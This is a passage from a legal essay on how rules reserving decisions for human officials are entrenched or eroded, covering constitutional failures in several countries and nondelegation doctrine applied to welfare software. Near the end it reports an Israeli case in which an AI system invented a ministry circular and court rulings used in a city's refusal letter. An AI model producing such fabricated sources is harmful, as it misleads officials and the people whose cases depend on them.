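Colombia's case better illustrates gradual erosion because the change came in two steps. The 1991 constitution limited presidents to one four-year term. In 2004 Congress amended it to permit one re-election, and the Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 2005. Supporters of President Álvaro Uribe then collected millions of signatures for a second re-election, and in 2009 Congress passed a law calling a referendum on it.

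In February 2010, Colombia's Constitutional Court voted seven to two to cancel a referendum on letting President Álvaro Uribe run for a third term. It found serious procedural faults, including campaign spending above the legal limit. It also held that a third term would replace the constitution rather than amend it. The drafters had staggered the terms of other senior officials so that no president would choose most of the people meant to check presidential power, and twelve years in office would defeat that design. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

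Garlicki and Roznai doubt that courts can use this kind of review against a series of small amendments, none of which is a serious violation by itself. Colombia's 2010 case partly answers this doubt, because the judges considered the combined effect of both steps. But that effect was easy to assess, because each step was a formal proposal to change the constitution and presidential terms are simple to count. When an agency's officers go from spending 4.8 minutes on each case to 29 seconds, there is no amendment for a court to review.

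### Locking the lock

Suppose section 1 of the welfare statute requires an officer to decide, and section 2 allows repeal of section 1 only by a two-thirds vote. In a legislature of 100, a majority of 51 cannot repeal section 1 directly, but it can repeal section 2 and then section 1. **Double entrenchment** closes this gap by protecting the amendment rule as strongly as the provisions it covers. Here, that means extending the two-thirds requirement to section 2 itself.

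New Zealand's Electoral Act requires the support of 75 percent of members of parliament, or a referendum, to change rules such as the voting age. But a simple majority could repeal the section that imposes this requirement, because the requirement does not cover that section. Parliament has nevertheless respected the arrangement since it adopted the first version in 1956. This kind of protection can therefore last while the parties support it, but it would do little to keep a decision in human hands if they agreed that software should take it over.

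Eternity clauses, which make parts of a constitution unamendable, often don't protect themselves from amendment. Portugal's 1976 constitution made collective ownership of the means of production an unamendable principle. In 1989 parliament removed it from the list of unamendable principles, and nobody asked the Constitutional Court to review the change. Some lawyers accept such a change if parliament first repeals the protection and then the protected rule, while others think one step is enough. Roznai rejects both views and argues that courts should treat every eternity clause as protecting itself, because otherwise the clause would be nearly meaningless.

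Sometimes the wording of a protected rule determines whether it can be removed in two steps. American scholars have debated whether Congress and the states could first repeal the guarantee of equal Senate votes and then reduce a small state's representation. The Constitution Annotated concludes that they could not, because the state would still have lost its equal vote without its consent. A drafter could use the same approach by forbidding the result, not just one way of reaching it.

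An entrenched rule also depends on the court that enforces it, and the rules about the court may be much easier to change than the entrenched rule itself. In Germany, most of the rules on the Constitutional Court's judges used to be in an ordinary statute. Karpenstein, in a statement to the Bundestag for the German Bar Association, recalled warnings from the 1960s that a simple majority could use that statute to gain dangerous influence over the court. On 19 December 2024 the Bundestag voted to protect the court in the Basic Law, as Hamenstädt describes in *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court*. The Bundesrat consented the next day, as recorded in its *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024). The protected rules include the number of judges and their twelve-year terms. They do not include the requirement that judges be elected by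 a two-thirds majority, so a simple majority can still change that requirement.

### Can a legislature bind its successors?

Most reserved decisions are in statutes, and the traditional view is that a statute cannot be protected from later legislation. In *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), English landowners relied on a 1919 Act about compensation for compulsory purchase. That Act declared that inconsistent provisions in other legislation would have no effect. A 1925 housing Act set less generous terms, and the Court of Appeal applied them. It held that Parliament cannot bind itself, even on the form of later legislation.

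Yet two years earlier, the courts had enforced a restriction made by an ordinary legislature. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales provided that nobody could abolish its upper house, or repeal this rule, without a referendum. After a change of government, both houses passed bills to repeal the rule and abolish the upper house, without asking the voters. Arthur Trethowan and other members of the upper house sued. Australia's High Court ruled for them, and in 1932 so did the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire.

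Lawyers call this a **manner-and-form** case. The parliament remained free to abolish the upper house, but it had to follow the procedure it had laid down. That procedure was binding because of a higher law, a British statute of 1865 that let colonial legislatures change their own constitution, powers and procedure only in the "manner and form" that existing law required. The case is limited by its dependence on that higher law. The Australia Act 1986 keeps a similar rule for the Australian states, again only for laws about the constitution, powers or procedure of their parliaments. The rule probably doesn't cover a law about who may stop a welfare payment. In 2005 some British judges suggested that the Westminster Parliament might also be able to bind itself on procedure, but they did not have to decide the point.

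In the United States, Posner and Vermeule argued against the traditional rule partly on the ground that nothing in the Constitution's text forbids Congress to entrench an ordinary statute. They also pointed out that legislatures routinely constrain their successors, for instance by borrowing money or signing long contracts, and that nobody thinks this illegitimate. They see entrenchment as another policy tool that legislators can use well or badly.

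The law professors John C. Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky published the main reply in 2003, defending the traditional rule on constitutional and democratic grounds. If entrenchment were allowed, a majority that expected to lose the next election would have a strong reason to lock in its programme. With 51 percent of the votes, it could achieve something close to what Article V reserves for much larger majorities. The comparison with debt is also weaker than it looks, because a later Congress that inherits a debt has less money to spend but can still pass any law by the ordinary procedure. An entrenched statute would take away that power. American courts continue to follow the traditional rule.

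In November 2022, New Zealand's parliament voted to require a 60 percent majority for any future law weakening public ownership of water services. Constitutional lawyers objected that parliament had previously entrenched only electoral rules and should not entrench ordinary policy. The government removed the clause the following month. Entrenching a rule on automated welfare decisions would probably meet the same objection.

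A legislature can still make an exception harder to pass unnoticed. In 2002 an English court held in *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* that later Acts do not repeal "constitutional statutes", such as the Human Rights Act, merely by being inconsistent with them, and that Parliament has to make its intention clear. If courts gave the welfare statute that status, a later fraud clause that never mentioned the officer would not displace the officer, though a simple majority could still do so with explicit wording.

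In some places, supporters of a rule can get it into a higher level of law. Californians can amend their state constitution by a simple majority vote after a petition, and the legislature cannot undo the amendment without voters' approval. The legislature therefore could not, on its own, override an amendment that kept a decision reserved for humans, but a valid federal law still could.

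## Where has constitutional entrenchment failed?

An entrenched rule depends on the body that votes on changes, the procedure that body must follow, the court that enforces the procedure, and the meaning of the protected words. Politicians and judges have defeated entrenched rules at each of these points.

| Country | What gave way | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | The voting body | The government enlarges the Senate, 1955 |
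| Hungary | The lock | Two-thirds of parliament repeal a four-fifths rule, 2010 |
| El Salvador | The lock, after the guardian | One assembly gains the power to amend the constitution alone, 2025 |
| Honduras | The guardian | Judges set aside an unamendable ban on re-election, 2015 |
| Germany | The meaning of the words | Judges read the eternity clause narrowly, 1970 and 2004 |

### South Africa: a bigger Senate

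The Union of South Africa began in 1910 under a British statute, the South Africa Act. In the Cape Province, men of any race could vote if they met certain property and literacy tests. Parliament could remove this right on the basis of race only if two-thirds of the members of both houses, sitting together, agreed. According to the summary of *Minister of the Interior v Harris*, this protection came from one section on voting and another on amendment. Parliament needed the same two-thirds majority to change the amendment section itself, an arrangement called double entrenchment.

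South Africa's Parliament weakened the constitutional protection of voting rights in the Cape before anyone breached it. In 1930 it gave the vote to white women only, and in 1931 it dropped the property and literacy tests for white men only. Neither law disqualified an existing voter, so neither needed a two-thirds majority, but both made the votes of non-white people in the Cape count for less. In 1936 Parliament did reach a two-thirds majority and moved Black voters in the Cape to a separate roll.

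After winning the 1948 election, the National Party wanted to do the same to the voters whom South African law called Coloured, most of them of mixed ancestry. It did not have the required two-thirds majority, so in 1951 it passed the Separate Representation of Voters Act by simple majorities in each house, relying on a 1937 ruling that Parliament no longer had to follow the special procedure. Four voters challenged the Act in court that August. According to the South African Institute of Race Relations, the court in Cape Town dismissed their case in October because the 1937 precedent bound it.

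The Appellate Division, the country's highest court, was free to overturn its own precedent. On 20 March 1952 its five judges unanimously held the Act invalid, according to liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*. Prime Minister D. F. Malan announced the same day that neither Parliament nor the people would accept the position.

Parliament first passed an Act that turned its own members into a "High Court of Parliament" with power to overrule the judges. The Spectator (1952) reported that only National Party members attended, because the opposition boycotted it, and that in August they gave the expected judgment. In November the Appellate Division struck down this Act as well. The five judges wrote separate opinions, but McWhinney, in *Court Versus Legislature in the Union of South Africa*, finds that they all assumed courts could strike down a law on Cape voters that Parliament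 had passed by the wrong procedure.

In 1953 and 1954 the government failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed in joint sittings of Parliament. It then passed two ordinary laws in 1955. One increased the number of appeal judges hearing challenges to Acts of Parliament from five to eleven, according to the South African History Archive. The other enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and changed how senators were chosen, which gave the National Party 77 seats. Added to the 94 of 159 lower-house seats the party had won in 1953, these gave it 171 of 248 votes in a joint sitting, five more than it needed.

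A joint sitting removed the Coloured voters from the common roll in February 1956. That November the enlarged court upheld the removal by ten votes to one. The majority reasoned that the South Africa Act let Parliament change the Senate's composition by ordinary law, and that its motive was irrelevant. Justice Oliver Schreiner dissented. He treated the change to the Senate and the removal of the voters as one scheme, and argued that a Senate built to supply the missing votes was not a house of Parliament within the meaning of the entrenched clause.

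The drafters had protected the rule and the amendment procedure, but not the membership of the body that voted. A modern statute could have the same gap. If it required two-thirds of a medical council to consent before software could take over a medical decision, a minister who could appoint extra members would control the outcome.

### Hungary: a two-thirds vote against a four-fifths rule

Hungary left communism with a heavily rewritten version of its 1949 constitution, which two-thirds of its single-chamber parliament could amend. In 1995 the governing coalition held 72 percent of the seats and could have written a new constitution alone. Parliament instead added Article 24(5), which required four-fifths of its members to approve the rules for preparing a new constitution. This gave the opposition a say in the process, but the parties never agreed on a text.

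In April 2010, Hungary's Fidesz party and its Christian Democratic ally won 53 percent of the vote and 263 of 386 seats, more than the 258 needed for a two-thirds majority but fewer than the 309 needed for four-fifths. In July they used their two-thirds majority to repeal Article 24(5) of the existing constitution. On 18 April 2011, parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44 with one abstention. The Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted the vote.

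Lawyers disagree about whether the four-fifths rule was still in force when Fidesz repealed it. On one view, the 1995 parliament made the rule for its own drafting project, and it lapsed when that parliament's term ended in 1998. Critics, including the political theorist Andrew Arato, held that it still applied. It had remained in the published constitution, and a four-fifths requirement achieves nothing if a two-thirds majority can delete it. The repeal somewhat supports the critics' view, since a government sure that the rule had lapsed would have had little reason to repeal it.

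Even if the rule was still in force, its text did not protect it from the ordinary amendment procedure. New Zealand's Electoral Act has the same gap. The Hungarian critics also had no court to turn to, because the Constitutional Court had long refused to review the content of constitutional amendments.

### El Salvador: loosening the lock first

El Salvador's 1983 constitution required two successive legislatures to approve an amendment, the second by two-thirds. It also declared the articles on alternation in the presidency unamendable.

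On 1 May 2021, the day El Salvador's new Legislative Assembly took office, President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, used its majority to dismiss all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, which enforces the constitution. That September their replacements ruled that a president could run for a second consecutive term, although several articles of the constitution appeared to forbid it. Bukele won the election of February 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote.

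The outgoing assembly then approved a change to Article 248, the amendment rule, in the last days of its term in April 2024. The next assembly ratified it in January 2025. This met the old rule's requirement of approval by two legislatures, but voters had already elected the second legislature before the first one acted. Unlike Sweden's rule, the old rule did not require an election between the two votes, so it did not guarantee that voters could respond.

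Under the new rule, a single assembly can approve an amendment and ratify it with three-quarters of its members. The old rule required two-thirds, but Nuevas Ideas held 54 of the 60 seats, enough to meet either threshold. Only the old rule's delay between approval and ratification could still have restrained the party. Amnesty International (2025) objected that removing the delay greatly shortened the time for public participation.

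The party used the new procedure on 31 July 2025, when the assembly voted 57 to 3 to allow indefinite re-election, lengthen presidential terms from five years to six and abolish the second round of presidential elections, according to Associated Press' *El Salvador approves indefinite presidential reelection and extends terms to six years* (2025). El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) reports that the party's leader in the assembly produced certificates from the official gazette to justify ratifying the amendments hours after their approval. The two sittings together lasted less than two hours, according to bne IntelliNews' *El Salvador removes presidential term limits as Bukele tightens grip on power* (2025).

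Bukele's supporters can fairly reply that he is very popular and that voters knew what they were electing. But drafters write such delays to restrain popular governments, since unpopular ones rarely have the votes to amend a constitution. The unamendable articles on alternation in office also failed, because the judges who could have enforced them owed their posts to Bukele's party.

### Honduras: judges against their own constitution

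On paper, Honduras had the strongest protection of the five. Its 1982 constitution barred former presidents from holding the office again. Article 239 also removed from office any official who proposed changing the ban and disqualified them from public office for ten years. Article 374 made both the ban and itself unamendable, so no legislature could lawfully lift the ban.

Honduras's Supreme Court set aside the constitution's ban on presidential re-election without the legislature amending it. Former president Rafael Callejas and a group of legislators from the governing National Party had asked the court's constitutional chamber to do so. Its five judges ruled unanimously in their favor on 22 April 2015, although one tried to withdraw his support the next day. They held that the ban conflicted with rights to free expression and political participation in both the constitution itself and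 the American Convention on Human Rights. President Juan Orlando Hernández then ran again and won a disputed election in November 2017.

India's Supreme Court had used general principles to protect a constitution from its amenders, whereas the Honduran judges used general rights against a specific clause that had been in the constitution from the start. Their reading of the convention was weak. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the convention, advised that it contains no right to indefinite re-election, but only in 2021, when Hernández was near the end of his second term.

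The judges' independence was also in doubt, because in December 2012 Congress, with Hernández presiding, had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges and appointed replacements. But an independent court can also defeat a clause in this way. For example, judges who sincerely believed that applicants had a right to a prompt decision might set aside a rule that made applicants wait for a human to decide.

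### Germany: what counts as "affecting" a principle

Germany's eternity clause, Article 79(3), is still in force, and the Federal Constitutional Court has never used it to strike down a constitutional amendment. Whether the clause has failed therefore depends on whether the court read it correctly, and its judges have disagreed about that.

In 1968 parliament amended Article 10 of the Basic Law, which protects the privacy of letters and telephone calls. Under the new text, quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Klass and Others v. Germany*, a statute could let the security services monitor people without telling them. It could also take review away from the courts and give it to bodies that parliament appointed. The state of Hesse and a group of judges and lawyers from Mannheim challenged the amendment.

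In its *Abhörurteil*, or wiretapping judgment, of 15 December 1970, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority treated Article 79(3) mainly as a barrier against using amendments to legalise a totalitarian regime. They held that an amendment does not "affect" a protected principle if it respects the principle in general and modifies it only for a special situation, for evidently appropriate reasons. They also read the amendment as requiring the authorities to inform people of the surveillance afterwards, once doing so no longer endangers its purpose, and struck down part of the accompanying statute on that basis.

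This test is poorly suited to stopping gradual erosion. Many exceptions could pass it one by one, since each can address its own special situation and still respect the principle "in general".

Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), the three dissenting judges, argued that the court had to judge the amendment as parliament wrote it, and that the majority could not uphold it by reading in a milder meaning. The text plainly allowed the authorities never to inform the person.

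The same disagreement returned when police wanted to bug homes. In 1998 parliament weakened Article 13, which protects the privacy of the home, by amending it to allow listening devices in investigations of particularly serious crimes. Police may bug a home only if other methods would be futile or disproportionately difficult, and only while the suspect is presumably there. The amendment also reserves the decision for judges, requiring authorisation from a panel of three or, in an emergency, a single judge.

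In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004*, six of the eight judges upheld this amendment. They held that human dignity absolutely protects a core of private life, such as intimate conversations with family members, and that the fight against crime can never outweigh it. But they found that the amendment itself did not violate dignity, because not every conversation at home belongs to that core and parliament could write a statute that kept police out of it.

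The court held much of the existing statute unconstitutional. The statute did not keep police out of the protected core, its list of crimes was too broad, and its rules on informing people afterwards were too weak. The judges required police to stop listening if they unexpectedly picked up a conversation from the protected core, and to delete the recording. Parliament had until 30 June 2005 to correct the law.

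Justices Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt agreed with the majority about the statute but considered the amendment void. They argued that police outside a closed room cannot tell whether a conversation is intimate until they have listened to it, so by the time they know they must stop, they have already intruded. The justices also repeated the 1970 objection that if the court supplies the limits parliament left out, parliament can write a sweeping amendment and still have it upheld. They read Article 79(3) as meant to stop the gradual dismantling of basic guarantees as well as their abolition.

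They ended by saying that people seemed to have grown used to the idea that once a technical means exists, society must tolerate its unrestricted use. If even the home was no longer off-limits, they argued, judges should apply the eternity clause strictly, "not to resist the beginnings, but to resist a bitter ending".

The German case is the closest precedent for technology weakening a legal protection. In the other four countries, a government wanted power and looked for a way around the rule. In Germany, new equipment made an intrusion possible, the possibility came to seem normal, and parliament and the court adjusted the rule to allow it. Rules that reserve decisions for humans could weaken in the same way. Once software can process benefit claims reliably, having an officer read each file may seem like a needless delay, and a court would then decide whether the latest exception is reasonable.

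However, the dissenters offered no evidence about public attitudes, and later events only partly support them. The weekly Jungle World predicted that parliament would satisfy the court's requirements on paper while following them less strictly in practice. But the government's annual reports show that prosecutors bugged homes in roughly thirty investigations a year before the ruling and in fewer than a dozen a year immediately afterwards. The limits that the majority read into the text had an effect, at least at first. The majority had also extended the original right to meet new technology. Article 13 had at first mainly kept officials from physically entering a home, and the judges held that it also covers listening from outside.

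The dissenters were right about the text. The amended Article 13 still permits bugging, and the absolute limits on it come mostly from the court's interpretation, which a later court could loosen without a vote in parliament.

### How quickly the protections went, and how often this happens

Hungary's was the quickest of the political failures. The new constitution came nine months after the repeal of the four-fifths rule. A single ruling ended the Honduran ban, though Congress had replaced most of the judges two years earlier. El Salvador's assembly abolished the term limit four years after dismissing the judges, and South Africa's government took five years to remove the Coloured voters from the common roll. These last two failures came in stages, but neither was gradual erosion in the strict sense, because each stage was a public act that opponents recognised and fought, and at the end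 the protection was gone.

South Africa's changes of 1930 and 1931 fit the description better, because they left the entrenched clause and the existing voters' rights untouched. The German case fits it best, because more than three decades passed between the first amendment and the second ruling, the eternity clause kept its wording throughout, and lawyers still argue about whether anything was lost.

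These five cases were chosen because something went wrong in each, and in a different way each time, so they can't show how often entrenchment fails or which route to failure is most common. Witkowski and Serowaniec (2021), in *Eternity Clause*, count such clauses in 59 of 193 constitutions. Honduras, El Salvador and Germany have each had one, but these figures don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many of the other clauses a government has seriously tested. A clause that works well may leave no record, since politicians who expect to lose in court don't propose amendments that would violate it.

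Some clauses have held when tested. In 2009 the main Czech parties agreed to end a political crisis by passing a one-off constitutional act that shortened parliament's term. The Constitutional Court struck down the act under the Czech eternity clause and cancelled the early election. *The Eternity Clause* (Preuss, 2019) describes the case and adds that the court has not strictly followed this precedent since. Preuss doubts that any clause can last if it depends on one court and most politicians and citizens no longer share the values it protects.

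## How do courts stop a power from being handed to someone else?

Entrenching the words "an officer must decide" does not settle how much of the decision the officer may hand to someone else. Courts answer that question with rules against delegation, which lawyers usually trace to the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, meaning that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again.

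The maxim comes from the law of agency. A family that hires an agent to sell its house has chosen that agent's judgment, so the agent may not let a stranger set the price. The agent may still have a clerk type the contract, and the family can allow a substitute. Whittingham (2025), in *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine*, finds the same reasoning in John Locke, who argued in 1690 that a legislature holds its power from the people and cannot pass it to others.

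The maxim is a presumption about what the giver of the power wanted, so the giver can set it aside. British courts assume that when Parliament gives a minister a power, it expects civil servants to use that power in the minister's name. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that this "Carltona principle" does not apply where Parliament requires the minister to act in person. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court used that exception to quash the 1970s convictions of Gerry Adams, the former Sinn Féin leader, for trying to escape from internment, because a junior minister had signed the detention order and the Secretary of State had never considered it. Such cases are unusual. Butler, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that the British rule now permits a great deal of delegation, and questions whether it suits decisions made by algorithms.

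Courts elsewhere use other tests, and one example helps to compare them. Suppose the welfare agency buys a program from a private company. The program reads each application and drafts a refusal with reasons if it finds the applicant doesn't qualify. The refusal takes effect when an officer approves it. The officer can edit or reject any draft but almost never does.

### Congress and its agencies

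The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Since 1825 the Supreme Court has accepted that Congress may leave others to "fill up the details". Courts still use the test that Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote in 1928, which allows Congress to delegate if the statute contains an **intelligible principle** for the recipient to follow. The statute in the 1928 case required the president to adjust tariffs to offset differences in production costs between the United States and its competitors.

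The Court has struck down federal statutes under the nondelegation doctrine only twice, both in 1935. In *Panama Refining*, Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, with no guidance on when to do it. In *Schechter Poultry*, Congress had let the president approve "codes of fair competition" that trade groups drafted for their own industries. *U.S. Federal and State Nondelegation Doctrines in Comparative Perspective* (Weldemariam, 2026) describes the federal doctrine since then as largely symbolic.

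In *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three against the latest attempt to revive the rule against delegation. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries. Congress set no maximum rate, and according to Whittingham the rate has risen from 4 to 37 percent of the companies' interstate and international revenue. The majority held that Congress had given enough guidance because the commission may collect only what is "sufficient" and may subsidise only services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use. The majority refused to require a numerical cap, since Congress could then meet the requirement by naming an enormous figure and leaving everything else open.

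A court applying this test to the drafted refusals would ask whether the welfare statute states clearly enough who qualifies for a benefit. If it does, the statute passes, whether an officer or a program reads the application. State courts can be stricter, which matters because states run much of the American welfare system. Weldemariam reports that judges in Massachusetts also ask whether a statute contains safeguards against the misuse of discretion. But even the stricter courts are mainly concerned with whether the legislature made the basic policy choices itself.

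### Private helpers and public supervisors

The company that wrote the program is outside the government, so a different American rule applies. The private non-delegation doctrine bars the federal government from giving unsupervised public power to a private body. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule's outline to two coal disputes. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest producers and their miners negotiate wages and hours that would bind smaller competitors. Congress then let boards of producers propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in 1940 because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance". A private body may therefore assist, as long as a public agency supervises it and keeps the final decision.

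*Consumers' Research* concerned how much thought has to go into that final decision. A private non-profit company estimates the telephone fund's costs every quarter, and the commission uses the estimates to set the rate. The commission appoints the company's board, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy. The challengers argued that in practice the commission rubber-stamps the figures. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, answered that it was legally irrelevant how often the commission corrected them. It was enough that the company's recommendations could not take effect without the commission's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

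Kagan had a sensible reason for not counting how often the commission corrected the company's figures. A commission that rarely changes them may be inattentive, but the company may also have cleared them informally beforehand, or the task may leave little to argue about. Likewise, if the welfare officer rarely changes the software's drafts, the officer may be careless or the software may be very good. A court does not need to find out which. No refusal takes effect without the officer's approval, so the arrangement satisfies this doctrine even if the officer approves every draft unread.

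The law is less settled where the output takes effect first and a public official reviews it later. Congress has let a private authority police doping and safety in horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and two federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether its enforcement powers are lawful. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Fifth Circuit found them unconstitutional because the authority's penalties normally apply at once and the FTC can only reverse them afterwards. People under investigation might also settle before the FTC saw their case. The Sixth Circuit upheld the powers against a challenge to the whole statute, partly because the FTC could write rules requiring the authority to ask permission first. Requests for Supreme Court review were pending in September 2026. If the welfare program stopped payments immediately and an officer reviewed only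 appeals, the agency would face the same dispute.

*Consumers' Research* also bears on gradual erosion, because the Fifth Circuit had reasoned that two delegations could be unlawful in combination even if each was lawful alone. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because the guidance Congress gives an agency and the help the agency takes from a company raise separate questions. The Court distinguished a 2010 case in which it had struck down two layers of job protection for officials without holding that either was unlawful by itself. In that case, both layers restricted the president's power to remove officials.

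That distinction leaves some room to challenge a series of changes for their combined effect. A welfare agency might shorten review times, then raise caseloads, then make approval the default. A challenger could argue that all these steps weaken the officer's control over the result. This would stretch the 2010 case a long way, since it concerned an agency's formal structure and not its working practices.

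An older American rule requires more of the officer. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that an official who must decide after a hearing has to consider the evidence personally, although assistants may sift it first. "The one who decides must hear," the Court wrote. But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court held that judges should not question the official about how he reached his decision. The duty still exists, but an applicant who suspects that nobody read the file has very few ways to prove it.

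### Germany: what parliament must settle itself

German courts limit which questions a legislature may leave to others. Under the essential-matters doctrine, which the Federal Constitutional Court developed in the 1970s, parliament must itself decide the questions that are essential to people's fundamental rights. The more seriously a measure affects those rights, the more precise the statute has to be. Article 80 of the Basic Law also requires a statute that allows the government to issue regulations to specify their content, purpose and scope.

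This doctrine has more force than the intelligible principle test. In 2003 the court ruled for Fereshta Ludin, whom the state of Baden-Württemberg had refused to employ as a teacher because she would not take off her headscarf in class. It held that school officials could not impose such a ban without a sufficiently clear statute. The state parliament passed one the following year, so the ruling moved the decision from officials to parliament but did not prevent the ban.

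The court's 1978 ruling on the Kalkar nuclear reactor could help against erosion. The judges held that parliament had made the essential choice in favour of nuclear power and could leave technical safety standards to others. They added that the constitution may oblige parliament to reconsider such a choice if unforeseen developments undermine its basis. A challenger could argue that software that can do most of a welfare agency's work is such a development.

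Whether a machine may refuse benefits is plausibly an essential matter, and German legislators have addressed it. Since 2017, a general rule has allowed agencies to issue fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves no discretion. A separate, looser rule for social benefits allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official.

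Neither rule covers the drafted refusals, because an officer approves them and they are only partly automated. The agency could probably introduce the program without a new vote in parliament. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, note that both partial and full automation can free civil servants for unusual cases, making the official something like a "process manager". For an applicant whose case the program treats as routine, the only difference between a partly and a fully automated refusal may be that an officer clicks to approve the first.

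### The European Union: whose choices are they?

In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, ran a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. The Authority left much of the work to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a bill based on their calculations, and in 1958 the Court of Justice annulled it.

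*Meroni* allows an institution to delegate "clearly defined executive powers" that a court can check against objective criteria. The institution may not delegate a wide discretion, because the recipient's choices would then replace its own and responsibility would pass to the recipient. The judges held that the High Authority's right to refuse approval did not give it enough control. They also relied on its admission that it adopted the figures of the bodies it had delegated to and could not add anything to them. After *Consumers' Research*, American judges would probably have accepted the same arrangement, at least if the High Authority had formally approved each figure.

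The court relaxed the rule in 2014, when it ruled on Britain's challenge to a power of the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency. The agency could ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) in an emergency. Deciding whether a market is in danger takes judgement, but the court upheld the power because the legislation set detailed conditions for its use, including consultation and time limits, and because courts could review it. It also noted that EU legislators had created the agency as a public body, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*.

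These cases govern EU institutions, so they would apply to a national welfare agency only by analogy. Under the 1958 reasoning, the program could check whether an applicant's income exceeds a fixed limit, but not decide whether the applicant had made reasonable efforts to find work. An officer's right to reject the program's draft decision would not change this if the officer never used it. Under the 2014 reasoning, the program might be allowed some judgement if a statute tightly defined the conditions and courts could review the results. A private supplier would still have a weaker claim to exercise that judgement than a public agency.

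### Israel's private prison

In 2004 Israel's parliament authorised one privately managed prison. The law gave the state extensive powers to supervise it, and supporters expected it to save money and improve conditions for inmates. The Israeli Supreme Court struck down the law by eight votes to one in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009).

The challengers had argued that inmates would suffer more abuse in a private prison. Most judges in the majority considered this too uncertain to justify overturning a statute. They held that the transfer itself violated the inmates' rights, however the company behaved. They reasoned that a state may take away someone's liberty only for a public purpose, so it matters whether the body that holds the prisoner acts for the public or mainly for profit. Nearly all of these judges also found that the transfer violated inmates'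 dignity by using them to make money for the company. Justice Ayala Procaccia relied more on the state's role, arguing that imprisonment is legitimate only if state bodies carry it out.

In *Constitutional limits to privatization*, Medina reads the decision as making prison privatisation unconstitutional whatever its expected results. Justice Edmond Levy dissented, arguing that the state had only exchanged its powers for powers of supervision, and that the court should wait and see how the prison performed. His approach is close to the American one, in which courts allow a delegation if it is adequately supervised.

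Under the majority's reasoning, the question in the benefit refusals would be who exercises the power to refuse. The officer's approval would be evidence but wouldn't settle the question, and neither an accurate program nor good oversight by the agency would make a real transfer of power lawful. This protection would be unusually durable because it wouldn't weaken as the software improved.

But extending the ruling from prisons to benefits is an argument the court did not make. Refusing a payment is much less severe than locking someone up. The concern about profit also applies better to a company paid for each case it processes than to a program that the state writes and runs itself. Procaccia's reasoning extends more easily to state-owned software, since one can doubt that a program is an organ of the state in her sense. None of the judges had to decide how much help an official can take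 before someone else is exercising the power.

In the Israeli Supreme Court case *Nevo Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality* (2026), the city of Ramat Gan had refused to provide a special-education pupil with transport to school from his father's home. Its letter quoted several sections of an education ministry circular that the father's lawyer could not find and the ministry had never heard of. An AI system had invented the circular, and some of the court rulings in the city's papers were also false or misdescribed. The city later agreed to provide the transport, which left only the father's legal costs in dispute.

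Vice President Noam Sohlberg, who wrote the Israeli Supreme Court's lead opinion, did not object to officials drafting decisions with AI, but said they must check both the reasoning and the result. He considered a decision arbitrary if it rests blindly on a machine's output. He based this on the present unreliability of the systems, and left open whether authorities could do without human involvement if AI became more reliable than professionals. His rule could therefore lapse as the technology improves, unlike the 2009 reasoning.

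Justice Gila Kanfi-Steinitz of the Israeli Supreme Court agreed with the result but also addressed delegation. Her opinion distinguished using AI as an aid, like a calculator or a drafting tool, from handing the decision itself to the system, which may sometimes be a prohibited delegation. She considered formal supervision insufficient, partly because of automation bias. In her view, officials need to understand the system's limits and have the skill and authority to reject its advice, so the welfare agency would have to show more than that the officer clicked.

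The judgment is narrower than the title of law.co.il's *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* (2026) suggests. The appeal concerned only costs, and Sohlberg described his remarks as preliminary. The court ordered the city to pay 30,000 shekels.

### Can software be a delegate?

A delegate is normally a person or institution that can hold a power and answer for its use. Software can do neither, so one could conclude that an officer who uses software has not delegated the power.

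Australia's Federal Court came close to this view in *Pintarich* (2018). An official had entered details into a template, and the tax office's computer produced a letter that appeared to waive the interest on a man's debt if he paid a lump sum. After he paid, the office demanded the interest. Two of the three judges ruled for the office, holding that the letter was not a decision because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The same reasoning would help an applicant whose refusal no officer had considered, since legally the agency would not yet have refused, but it would hurt an applicant who had been granted a benefit by a machine.

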